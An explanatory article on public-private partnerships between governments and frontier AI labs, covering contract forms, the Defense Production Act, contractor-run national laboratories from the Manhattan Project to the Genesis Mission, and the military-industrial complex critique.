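# Public-private AGI partnerships and the fusion of state and corporate power

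## What a public-private AGI partnership is, and the two views of it

A public-private AGI partnership is any arrangement in which a government and a private company share the funding, control, operation or use of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the day. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. The definition of partnership is deliberately broad, covering both an agency that buys access to a model and a lab that works under an order it would have refused if it could.

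Observers disagree about how these partnerships affect power. Those who take the fusion view argue that partnership pools state and corporate power and weakens the limits on both. Those who take the mutual-check view argue that it divides power, because each side can refuse, expose or block the other. Both groups cite real cases, often the same ones.

### What governments and labs need from each other

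Officials want frontier models for cyber operations, intelligence and military planning. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, mentions reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic had kept Mythos from general release because of its ability to find such weaknesses.

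A government cannot easily make such a model for itself. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former frontier-lab engineer, writes that there is no settled method, that training runs fall short for reasons that take intricate work to find, and that a handful of researchers determine whether a lab leads or trails. Meta hired top people away from its rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but by jhallard's account it had still not regained a place among the leaders by early 2026.

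According to the Cairo Review, the labs need chips, electricity, building permits, government contracts and access to foreign markets. They also need protection, and Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions.

Each side has something to trade. The state brings police and military force, the power to classify information, public money and legal immunity. As an example of immunity, The Conference Board, a business research group, notes that the president can approve agreements among companies that might otherwise violate antitrust and contract law. The company brings models, the engineers who make them and the computing power to run them. It also brings trade secrecy, which keeps its documents from the public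 much as classification keeps the state's, and lobbying, which can shape the rules it works under. Capture is the usual term for a public body coming to serve the company it ought to direct or regulate.

### The forms, from loosest to tightest

An ordinary purchase contract binds the two least. The lab sells access to its model and may attach a usage restriction, a term that forbids the customer certain uses. The customer may press for the opposite, an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use the model for anything the law permits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered language of that kind into all the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, recounts. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September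 2025.)

Under a testing or early-access agreement, officials see a model before the public does. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, called for a framework of this kind. According to Morrison Foerster, a law firm, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, labs may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and the order states that it does not create mandatory licensing.

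A government that holds shares in a company is a part-owner, with any votes or special rights the shares carry. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the US government now holds equity and sees these stakes as attempts to gain control, unlike past bailouts, which were meant to rescue companies. In a contractor-operated project, the government owns and funds the site, and a company or university runs it under contract.

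Under compelled production, a company stays in private hands but loses its right to refuse the government as a customer. Under full nationalization, the government takes ownership of the company. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for full nationalization from the left because he sees AI companies embedding themselves in the security state. Soft nationalization stops well short of government ownership, but gives the government growing control through contracts, rules and access rights.

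| Form | Who owns the model | Who operates it | Who decides its uses | Who can walk away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Company | Company, sometimes on government networks | Both, through the contract's terms | Either, on the contract's terms |
| Testing or early access | Company | Company; officials test it | Company, under government pressure over release | Either, on paper |
| Government shareholding | Company, with the state as part-owner | Company | Management; the state as far as its votes or special rights reach | The state, by selling its shares |
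| Contractor-operated project | Government | Company or university | Government | Either, when the contract ends; the model stays |
| Compelled production | Company | Company | Government, within the order | The state; the company can only go to court |
| Full nationalization | Government | Government | Government | Individual employees, by resigning |

These are typical cases, and a contract can change any cell in the table. A government can also have strong control in one column and little in another. One with a tenth of a lab's shares may have no say over how the lab's models are used, while one that owns nothing can settle a particular contract entirely by order. The Cairo Review concludes that the contest has moved from ownership to authority, especially the authority to decide when a model is safe enough for broad release.

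### How the Defense Production Act works

The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law, is the basis for compelled production in the United States. It lets the president direct private production and give government orders priority. Congress passed it for the Korean War with seven sets of powers, called titles, and renewed only three in 1953. The power to requisition property was among those that expired, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, so the act now gives the government power over a company's orders but not its ownership. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes the three remaining titles. Title I contains the powers to compel, and Title III provides funding through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Title VII covers definitions, agreements with industry, and the information-gathering power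 that President Biden used to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests.

Title I contains two quite different powers. The first, priority, moves a government order to the front of the queue, so the Pentagon would get the same model as every other customer, only sooner. Agencies use this power regularly. The second lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary, and make a company accept a contract. CRS says that to use Title I, the president must find both that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Rozenshtein, drawing on the former military appeals judge James Baker, writes that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

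How much the act could force a lab to do depends on the demand. If the government wanted an existing model without the lab's usage restrictions, its lawyers would call this the same product on different terms, since the model does not change. The lab would answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no other version. Federal rules help the lab somewhat, because a company may reject an order for an item it does not supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad allocation language favors the government in this dispute. A demand that the lab retrain the model to remove its refusals is harder to defend. The retrained model looks much more like a new product, and it is unsettled whether training choices count as expression under the First Amendment.

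A lab that defied an order would risk criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order within days. Officials may never need to issue an order. "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage," Baker writes. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act during a dispute over usage restrictions. Lawfare reported that he then apparently dropped the threat in favor of a supply chain risk designation, a legal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds. Threatening to use the act implied that the company's product was indispensable, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a danger.

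The act also expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. It lapsed as recently as October and November 2025. The latest extension, in a stopgap spending law (text in the Congressional Record on GovInfo), runs only to December 11, 2026. A House bill would extend the act to 2031 and limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but as of August the Senate had no companion bill.

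### The fusion view

People who see these partnerships as a fusion of state and corporate power start from the different limits on each side. Constitutions, warrant requirements and freedom-of-information laws bind the state, while companies are constrained by competitors, lawsuits and customers who can leave. In a partnership, each side can take advantage of the other's exemptions. Officials may buy data from a company that they would need a warrant to collect themselves, and the company may say the information is classified when a reporter asks what it sold.

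Critics of these partnerships can cite the 2026 testing framework as an example. The White House finalized it in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The big companies had read it, but most open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, had not. For this reason, Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, regards the secrecy as a commercial favor. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that tech giants were also pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing while the White House worked with firms on secret safety measures.

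Some of the evidence fits a simpler account, in which the state dominates the labs. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described an administration dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute and a critic of the president, argues that the "voluntary" framework became a de facto licensing system once the administration put export controls on Anthropic's models in June, without explicit authority from Congress. Anthropic did not choose those controls, but a lab that needs official permission to sell has a strong reason to cooperate with the government. On the fusion view, this kind of domination is one way that state and corporate power merge.

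Public money can have the same effect more gently. In October 2026 the administration was spending from a $1 billion Defense Production Act fund on pipelines, power lines and a refinery. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes officials announcing the grants beside Republican candidates in contested races. None of that money was for AI, but the spending shows how much room the act leaves for rewarding political allies.

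The most serious argument in the case is specific to AI. A government that wanted to watch or repress millions of people has always needed many others to do the work, and some of them refused, stalled or leaked information. Capable models could replace these workers. A regime that once needed the consent of thousands of officers and clerks would then need only that of a few executives whose company gets part of its revenue from government contracts.

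### The mutual-check view

Defenders of partnership argue that the alternatives are worse. If a company builds AGI alone, few people outside it will know enough to stop its misuse. If a state builds it alone, the people in the laboratory take orders from the executive they would have to restrain. A partnership involves two organizations with separate staffs and separate legal duties. A company can sue the president and take its complaint to Congress, the press or its investors, which a government department can hardly do. The state can test a company's models, prosecute its managers or stop its exports. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against labs that do not cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). This can be seen as a check on corporate power or as a way to make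 companies obey without a vote in Congress.

The strictest form of the arrangement is a dual veto, in which an action needs the consent of both the company and the government. Few existing partnerships formally include one, but the company may have something close to a veto in practice because so much of a lab's value lies in what its employees know.

jhallard offers a thought experiment in which the government wins every legal dispute with an AI lab, and asks what it would gain. The government first obtains an existing model on its own terms, but within a quarter that model is no longer at the frontier. It then demands the newest model and finds that it has been trained to refuse some requests. It compels the lab to retrain the model, but the new version arrives late because people have stopped working nights. Then a few senior researchers resign. Investors begin to price in political risk,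 and the lab struggles to pay for computing it has already ordered. The government must underwrite the company to keep it alive, and ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind.

The scenario is invented, and it depends on guesses about how engineers and investors would behave. Losing access to frontier models would hurt a cyberwarfare unit badly, but jhallard concedes that older models are good enough for some military work. They may well be good enough to sort intercepted email. If so, a lab has the least bargaining power over the uses most feared by people who see these partnerships as a fusion of state and corporate power.

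If one company refuses to provide something, the government may be able to get it from another supplier. This is called substitution, and it makes the company's veto much weaker than a dual veto. By February 2026, other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too, which left Anthropic isolated, as Rozenshtein notes.

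### Four questions to put to each case

1. **Can either side refuse?** The legal right matters, and so does the price of using it. A lab may be free to decline a contract and still face exclusion from government business if it does.
2. **Does refusal stop the act?** It does if nobody else can supply the same thing. Otherwise the refusal may delay the act, or make it more expensive, or do nothing at all.
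3. **Can outsiders see what the partners do?** Courts, legislators, reporters and rival companies can only object to what they know about. A dispute that breaks into the open tells them more than years of smooth cooperation.
4. **Who depends on whose money?** A company with many customers can lose the government and survive, while one that lives on a single agency will think hard before it says no. Dependence can also run the other way, when officials cannot let a supplier fail.

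At the end of 2026, US frontier labs are privately owned, though in June President Trump showed interest in taking government stakes in them. They sell to the government under contract and face strong pressure to show it their most capable models before release. The rules for that early access were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models they covered.

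## Government laboratories run by contractors, 1942 to today

The United States has used one of these forms, the contractor-operated laboratory, for more than eighty years. The Army's Manhattan Project developed the first atomic bombs this way, and people who want a government AGI project often call it a new Manhattan Project. Companies, universities and nonprofit groups still run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, including the three that design and maintain nuclear weapons.

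### The first operators

In late 1942 the Army needed a factory to make plutonium, a metal that chemists had produced only in specks. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the chemical company DuPont to design, build and operate it. DuPont's executives were reluctant. In the 1930s senators had accused the company of profiteering from the First World War, and nobody could say what a reactor accident might cost. The executives agreed on terms that dealt with both problems. The government would pay all of DuPont's costs plus a fee of one dollar, keep any patents, and protect the company against losses and claims. DuPont did not want to stay in the atomic business, and in 1946 General Electric took over the plant at Hanford, in Washington State.

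The University of California began running Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, in 1943. Nobody could specify the work in advance, so the government gave the university what the Energy Department's Office of Inspector General (2021) called "an undefined and open-scope contract to build atomic bombs". The university employed the scientists, including the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and bought their equipment. The Army owned the site, guarded it and censored the mail. Robert Underhill, the university officer who handled the contract, did not know at first what the laboratory was for.

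Congress kept the contractor arrangement when it moved the laboratories to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and the Energy Department inherited them in 1977. According to the department's Office of Science in *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the model was meant to recruit the best scientific and technical talent and get the work done.

### How the arrangement works

The government owns the land, buildings, equipment and nuclear material. It can also use the results for free, although since the 1980s universities and nonprofit operators have been able to take ownership of many of their inventions and license them to companies.

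Operators withdraw federal money without first submitting an invoice for review, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The operator's ledger feeds directly into the Energy Department's accounts, and the contract lets the operator do the work it thinks the mission requires and charge for it. In 2023, the department committed more than $36 billion to contracts for running its facilities.

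The operator earns a fee on top of its costs. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) describes how the Department of Energy sets this fee in its contracts for cleaning up nuclear sites. Some contracts pay a base amount plus an award that depends on how well officials think the contractor has performed. Others adjust the fee by a formula that compares actual costs with a target. If the work runs over budget, the government generally bears the extra cost.

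DuPont's protection against claims became a general rule in 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. If a nuclear accident at a government site harms the public, the government pays the claims against the operator up to a legal limit, even if the operator was grossly negligent. The Department of Energy can fine operators for breaking its nuclear safety rules, and prosecutors can charge them with crimes. The department also often pays operators' ordinary legal bills. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016) reported that the department had reimbursed contractors more than $84 million in legal costs over five years without consistently checking that the payments were allowable.

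The operator hires the staff, but the Energy Department grants or refuses each security clearance, which gives officials power over people they do not employ. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance, which ended his career as a government adviser. The Energy Department also checks the operating company for foreign ownership.

These laboratories are legally classed as federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). Their operating contracts typically run for several years, with options to extend. Before a contract ends, the contracting officer reviews whether the government still needs the laboratory and recommends that the energy secretary continue or end its sponsorship, under the department rule *Reviewing FFRDC's*. An operator can stay for decades. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until 2006, when the department replaced it, after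 a series of security and management failures, with a company in which the university was a partner. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a report for Congress, still lists the award of operating contracts without competition as an issue for lawmakers.

Competition for these contracts has not always worked well. In 2022 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, canceled a contract worth up to $28 billion to run its main production sites, six months after awarding it to a joint venture of Fluor and Amentum. Losing bidders had protested, citing a former NNSA employee's conflict of interest, according to Defense Daily's *Big Civilian Nuke Sites Contract Canceled Amid Conflict of Interest Controversy*. The agency then extended the contract of the existing operator, a group led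 by Bechtel, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA kills controversial award to manage main weapons production sites*.

An operator can leave fairly easily without stopping the work. When DuPont left, General Electric kept making plutonium in the reactors DuPont had built, because the government owned everything the next operator needed. Most of the staff stay when the operator changes and work for the new one. A frontier AI lab that walked away from a government contract would keep its models and most of its researchers, so its departure would disrupt the work more, at least until another lab offered something as good.

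### Whether officials can judge the work

In 1961 President Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, to review the government's use of research contractors. The Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), better known as the Bell Report, describes how federal research spending had grown from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to more than $10 billion, with outside institutions doing over 80 percent of the work.

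Bell's group worried most about the officials who had to direct this work. Contractors paid better than the civil service and were drawing away its best engineers. Many officials in charge of major programs earned much less than the contractors' staff who worked on parts of them. An official who cannot follow a technical argument has to take the contractor's word for it, and outside advice then becomes "de facto technical decisionmaking". The group also saw that a series of contracting decisions, each sensible on its own, could leave the government unable to manage its own programs before anyone noticed. It thought the Defense Department had already come "dangerously close" to letting contract employees do the work of senior officials.

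The group still recommended that the partnership continue, with better pay for federal scientists and more challenging work for the government's own laboratories. In *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Kennedy (1962) told Congress that he had approved the report. Bell and his colleagues asked whether a corporation that gets all its money from the government is public or private, but said they would not try to settle such issues.

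The loss of competence they feared is easy to see in the Energy Department's cleanup office today. Its federal staff fell from 1,272 to 856 between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, leaving vacant 45 percent of the positions it needed, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). Most of those who left in 2025 accepted the administration's deferred resignation offer. The remaining staff oversee more than 25,000 contractor workers.

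With so few people, the office depends heavily on contractors to find and report their own problems. GAO examined how the office judged these self-monitoring systems at three sites and found that neither the office nor the department had defined what made one effective. Officials at Hanford rated their contractor's system effective even though the contractor's own review had found that it improperly closed and poorly documented nearly 40 percent of a sample of its most serious issues. In 2024 the department's internal assessors found that four contractors had labeled hundreds of nuclear safety violations and deficiencies as optional improvements, lessons learned or suggestions.

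The department has also been deliberately moving decisions to contractors. Its Office of Science let laboratory directors, who are contractor employees, approve key steps in 20 construction projects at nine laboratories. According to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026), officials said that faster approvals and fewer independent reviews could save money. GAO replied that dropping some reviews could make cost estimates less reliable and delay the discovery of problems, although the changes were too new to have shown any effect.

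In 1990 GAO put the department's contract management on its High Risk List of government operations that are especially vulnerable to fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement. In 2009 GAO narrowed the entry to NNSA and the cleanup office because the Office of Science had made progress. Both were still listed in July 2026, when GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) counted 270 recommendations that the department had yet to carry out, 24 of them high priority.

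The Energy Department's cleanup office estimates that its remaining work could last until 2100 and cost between $641 billion and $840 billion. Overruns on NNSA's major construction projects rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and combined delays rose from 9 years to 30, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026). GAO attributes the overruns and delays to suppliers and input prices as well as management, so the contracting model explains only part of them. The Office of Science uses the same kind of contract and has been off GAO's High-Risk List for 17 years.

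### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Rockwell International, an aerospace company, had run it for the Energy Department since 1975. In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. The department had known of problems for years. An internal memo from 1986, which the FBI cited in its search warrant application, called some of the plant's waste facilities "patently illegal". The department had still kept paying Rockwell performance bonuses.

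Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes, five of them felonies, and paid an $18.5 million fine. Prosecutors charged no individuals. Grand jurors had wanted to indict people at both the company and the department, and some jurors protested publicly. The judge sealed their report and later released only an edited version.

People living near the plant had sued Rockwell and Dow Chemical, the previous operator. The companies settled in 2016 for $375 million, which taxpayers paid because the government had promised to cover such claims.

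Supporters of the mutual-check view can cite the federal raid on a secret federal weapons plant and the guilty plea by Rockwell, a large contractor, but the check came from investigators in other agencies who had no stake in the plant's output. Neither partner had stopped the other. The Energy Department wanted weapon cores and Rockwell wanted its fee, and both got what they wanted as long as production continued.

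### How secrecy adds up

Several kinds of secrecy limit what outsiders can learn about a weapons laboratory, the first of which is classification. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government declassifies it. A company's employees are therefore under the same restrictions as officials.

Unclassified information may still be a trade secret. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information, and a 2019 Supreme Court decision made this easier. Courts previously asked whether release would cause a company substantial competitive harm. Now it is generally enough that the company normally keeps the information private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private.

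The act also covers only agency records, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that a private organization's files do not become agency records merely because the government paid for the work. But Energy Department contracts make most of a laboratory's operating records government property, which people can request even when the operator holds them. The operator owns its personnel files, internal financial records and much of its legal correspondence.

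Suppose a reporter requests the file on an accident at a weapons laboratory. Officials first remove anything classified, then ask the contractor that runs the laboratory which parts it considers confidential business information. The contractor's lawyers may have also investigated the accident, and their memo may belong to the company, in which case the request doesn't cover it. Each step may be lawful and even reasonable, but the reporter may still get very little.

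Secrecy of this kind can last for decades. In December 1949, staff at Hanford, by then run by General Electric, deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in a secret military test of ways to detect Soviet plutonium production. People living downwind learned of it only in 1986, when the Energy Department released about 19,000 pages of records under pressure from reporters and local groups.

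Congress has access to classified information and its own auditors. Even so, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), members have found it difficult to work out the total cost of the weapons programs because contractors track and report their costs in different ways. These layers of secrecy are probably the best evidence for the fusion view in the history of the laboratories.

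### Judgement from outside the chain of command

One argument for the model is the independence it gives laboratory directors. A director works for the operator, so an official who dislikes the director's technical opinion cannot simply order a different one. The best example is the yearly assessment of the nuclear stockpile. President Clinton introduced it in 1995, when the United States had stopped explosive nuclear tests and needed another way to know whether its weapons would work. Congress later wrote it into law.

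Each year the directors of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia assess whether the nuclear weapons are safe and reliable, and whether any problem calls for an explosive test. Each laboratory also has a team of its own experts challenge the findings. The directors report to the secretaries of energy and defense, who may add comments but must pass the reports unchanged to the president, who sends them to Congress. In the first quarter-century of these assessments, the directors did not call for a return to testing, although they had the most work and money to gain from it.

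This independence has limits. NNSA rates each operator's performance every year and sets much of its fee, so a director who embarrasses the agency could cost the operator money. Directors can also use their standing to press for policies that suit their laboratories. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore argued against a complete test ban in a meeting with President Carter, an early case of contractors influencing the policy they worked under. The Bell Report credits some nonprofit advisers with independence from government, but specifically excludes contractor-operated facilities. It supports those facilities on the grounds that the government could keep most of its control while gaining flexibility in staffing and management.

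The law on the assessments is the main protection for the directors' judgement, because it names the people who must report and forbids their superiors to edit their reports. A company that operates a site without such a law has much less protection. No similar law lets the head of an AI lab report directly to the president and Congress on whether a model is safe.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The first $320 million went largely to the national laboratories, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang 2025).

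AI companies joined in December 2025, when the Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD. In the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called these partnerships "only the beginning". According to GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a conference that the approach was to skip a long process and "make a business deal that works for industry and government".

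The terms for research teams that receive Genesis money are easier to examine. The Department of Energy's *Other Transaction Agreement for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) is a template for agreements that fall outside most federal purchasing rules. Each agreement includes either open or proprietary terms for the team's data. Team members also negotiate an agreement among themselves, which may include separate terms for using data and working with the department's laboratories. In an earlier version of the template, the department calls the arrangement a public-private partnership and includes sections on reporting, disputes and termination. The template does not apply to the agreements with the 24 organizations.

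The Genesis Mission had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). In *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, Horwath (2026) reports that the two laboratories lead 13 of the projects announced in July, and puts the whole program at $5 billion. The department set up a consortium for the mission in February, and by July its members had committed more than $800 million in support (Department of Energy, 2026).

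The mission still rests on an executive order, which a later president could revoke. Its director, Darío Gil, said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that it needs more research money from Congress and a bipartisan law to make it last. In November he disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

Genesis follows the older model most closely in its use of the national laboratories. Their operators work under the same kind of contract that the University of California accepted in 1943, and the weapons laboratories bring clearances and classified data to the program. The government is also choosing partners first and working out the details later, much as it did during the war, but now without a war to justify the hurry.

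The government owned the Hanford reactors and the designs that came out of Los Alamos, but a frontier lab that joins Genesis keeps its models. Companies are also putting money and equipment into government sites. Slides from the Department of Energy (2026) list new laboratory supercomputers built in partnership with AMD, Oracle and Nvidia. When the department announced the AMD partnership in October 2025, an official said that the government would host the machines, the company would supply them along with capital, and both would use the computing power. DuPont worked at Hanford for a fee of one dollar and left no property of its own there. The new partners will have property and continuing business inside the laboratories, which gives them more bargaining power than the wartime operators had and more to lose in a dispute.

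Federal officials will also need someone to tell them whether the companies' models work as promised. Scientists at laboratories such as Argonne and Los Alamos are best placed to do this, but they are contractor employees themselves and may be working with the same companies on Genesis projects.

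## The military-industrial complex critique, 1956 to the 2010s

The Bell Report, published in 1962, left open whether a company funded entirely by the government is public or private. Critics of the arms industry were already using the phrase "military-industrial complex" to describe where the two overlap. It refers to the armed forces, the companies that supply them, and the officials and legislators who decide what to buy. People who use the phrase nearly always mean it as a criticism. They think these groups have come to depend on each other so heavily that neither voters nor markets can restrain them, which is an early version of the fusion view.

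### Four accounts of who is in charge

In *The Power Elite*, the Columbia University sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956) set out the argument before the phrase "military-industrial complex" existed. He described the people at the top of the armed forces, the large corporations and the executive branch. The Cold War had given the country what he called "a permanent-war economy and a private-corporation economy", in which generals needed weapons and executives needed orders. Both groups gained power as a result, while professional politicians in Congress slipped to the middle ranks. Members of the elite had mostly gone to the same kinds of college and belonged to the same clubs, and they could move into one another's jobs.

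Mills claimed that people who share an outlook, and who see most problems in military terms, will agree on the major decisions without having to conspire. He rejected the term "ruling class," which readers often apply to his theory, because it assumes that the rich govern and leaves no room for generals or officials who act independently. He also allowed for quarrels inside the elite and warned against guessing a man's policies from his background.

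President Dwight Eisenhower, a retired general, made the phrase "military-industrial complex" famous in his farewell broadcast of January 1961. In the National Archives transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he calls the arms industry's growth an "imperative need" but warns that the complex could gain "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". The influence could be unsought because millions of people drew their pay from defense and could distort policy just by wanting to keep their jobs. Salisbury (2024) writes in *Beyond the Iron Triangle*, a doctoral thesis on the idea's history, that Eisenhower considered adding "congressional" to the phrase but dropped the word to avoid seeming to scold the legislature.

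Few people quote the next part of the speech, which is about research. Eisenhower feared that federal money would dominate the country's scholars, since for many of them a government contract had become "virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity". He also feared the reverse, that "public policy could itself become the captive of a scientific-technological elite", through its knowledge rather than its money. Bell's group raised the same worry about contractors a year later.

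Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia, thought Eisenhower's picture was out of date by 1970. In *Pentagon Capitalism* he argued that Robert McNamara, the defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, had turned a loose alliance into a centrally managed business. Robert Heilbroner, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, quotes its thesis as "Government is business". About 15,000 officials could arrange contracts, and another 25,000 administered and checked them. They could pay a company hundreds of millions of dollars in advance or ruin it by canceling an order. Contractors also used more than $5 billion worth of government-owned plant and equipment. On this account, a company like Lockheed, which made 88 percent of its sales to the government, was more like a division of a very large firm with its head office in the Pentagon.

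Melman worried most about the resources this firm took from the rest of the economy. In *How the Military Economy Works*, Melman (1974) argued that military research absorbed more than half of the country's research and development effort, and that civilian industries fell behind foreign competitors because they lacked engineers and new machinery.

In *The Iron Triangle* (1981), Gordon Adams, an analyst at the Council on Economic Priorities, described a bargain among the Pentagon, Congress and military contractors that none of them managed. Officials want larger budgets, legislators want jobs for their districts and campaign money, and companies want orders, so each can give the others something they value. Adams examined the companies' Washington offices, campaign contributions, hiring of government staff and seats on federal advisory committees. Salisbury quotes his conclusion that the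 triangle, once formed, "is set with the rigidity of iron". Adams thought its members eventually lose sight of the difference between their own interest and the public's. He proposed fairly mild remedies, mainly more disclosure and closer public scrutiny.

These accounts predict different outcomes when the military and a contractor disagree. Suppose the Army no longer wants a tank and the manufacturer wants to keep building it. Melman would expect the Pentagon to win, because he saw it as the contractors' head office. Adams would expect the company and its allies in Congress to make the Army keep buying the tank. Mills would expect such disputes to be rare, or at least minor. Eisenhower's warning is compatible with almost any outcome, which may be one reason people still cite it.

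According to The New Republic's *Whatever Happened to the Power Elite?*, Mills's liberal and conservative contemporaries both derided his book, which contradicted the prevailing belief that government was a neutral umpire among competing interests. In 1958 the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that anyone who believed in a ruling elite should test the claim by finding a set of important decisions on which the elite and other people disagreed, and seeing who usually won.

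### How a weapons program becomes hard to stop

The Pentagon awarded $304.9 billion in contracts in fiscal year 2016, 46 percent of its budget and 64 percent of all federal contract awards, according to Carril and Duggan's *Appendix for “The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement”* (2020).

Contracts of this size usually create jobs at suppliers in dozens of states. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) describes a 1987 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 537 industries, which found that the number selling at least a tenth of their output to defense, directly or through other firms, rose from 21 in 1977 to 45 in 1985. Civilian markets were shrinking for many of these industries, so they had less to fall back on.

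Legislators then have a reason to protect the work in their districts, even when they vote against a war. *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex* (Rosen 1973), a collection of studies, concluded that members of Congress from defense-dependent districts were not significantly more hawkish than others.

Rosen's contributors found that weapons tended to pass from development into production with little resistance, especially when a major factory was idle. Melman had noticed that for more than a decade the large firms tended to receive a new contract as an old one ran down. He thought this was too regular to be chance and took it as proof of central planning. The pattern could also result from many officials separately deciding that they did not want to lose a supplier.

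Suppliers can influence what the government asks for as well as what it buys. Their executives sit on advisory committees, and their employees work inside Pentagon offices. In 2008 GAO interviewed officials at 21 defense offices with large contractor workforces and concluded that some contractor employees should be subject to stricter safeguards against conflicts of interest.

Finally, secrecy can hide a failing program until the money is spent. The Navy's A-12, a stealth attack plane that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing in the late 1980s, was so highly classified that few auditors or congressional staff could examine it. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was on course. Within weeks the companies told the Navy that the plane was late and that they could not build it for the agreed price. According to The American Prospect (2001),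 researchers published detailed studies of the health and welfare bureaucracies, but serious economic analysis of the defense industry largely disappeared after Vietnam because so few social scientists could see inside the Pentagon.

### Former officials on the payroll

Critics of the complex pay close attention to the revolving door, the movement of people between the Pentagon and its suppliers. They fear that an official who hopes for a job with a contractor will treat it leniently, and that a former official will use old friendships to win business.

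GAO has twice counted former Pentagon officials working for contractors, by matching Pentagon personnel files against tax records. *Defense Contracting* (2008) reported that 52 large contractors employed 2,435 former generals, admirals, senior executives and acquisition officials (the staff who manage programs and sign contracts) in 2006. GAO estimated that at least 422 of them could have been working on contracts that their old office or command was responsible for, and at least nine on contracts they had once overseen themselves. A separate 2008 GAO report with the same main title covers contractor employees inside defense offices.

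GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) covered only 14 contractors and found that in 2019 their recent hires included 1,718 such officials. Raytheon had 315, Northrop Grumman 289, General Dynamics 287 and Lockheed Martin 253, while five firms that sold mostly ordinary commercial goods and services had at most 88 combined. Only 75 of the 1,718 had been generals or admirals, and more than nine in ten had been mid-ranking acquisition officials.

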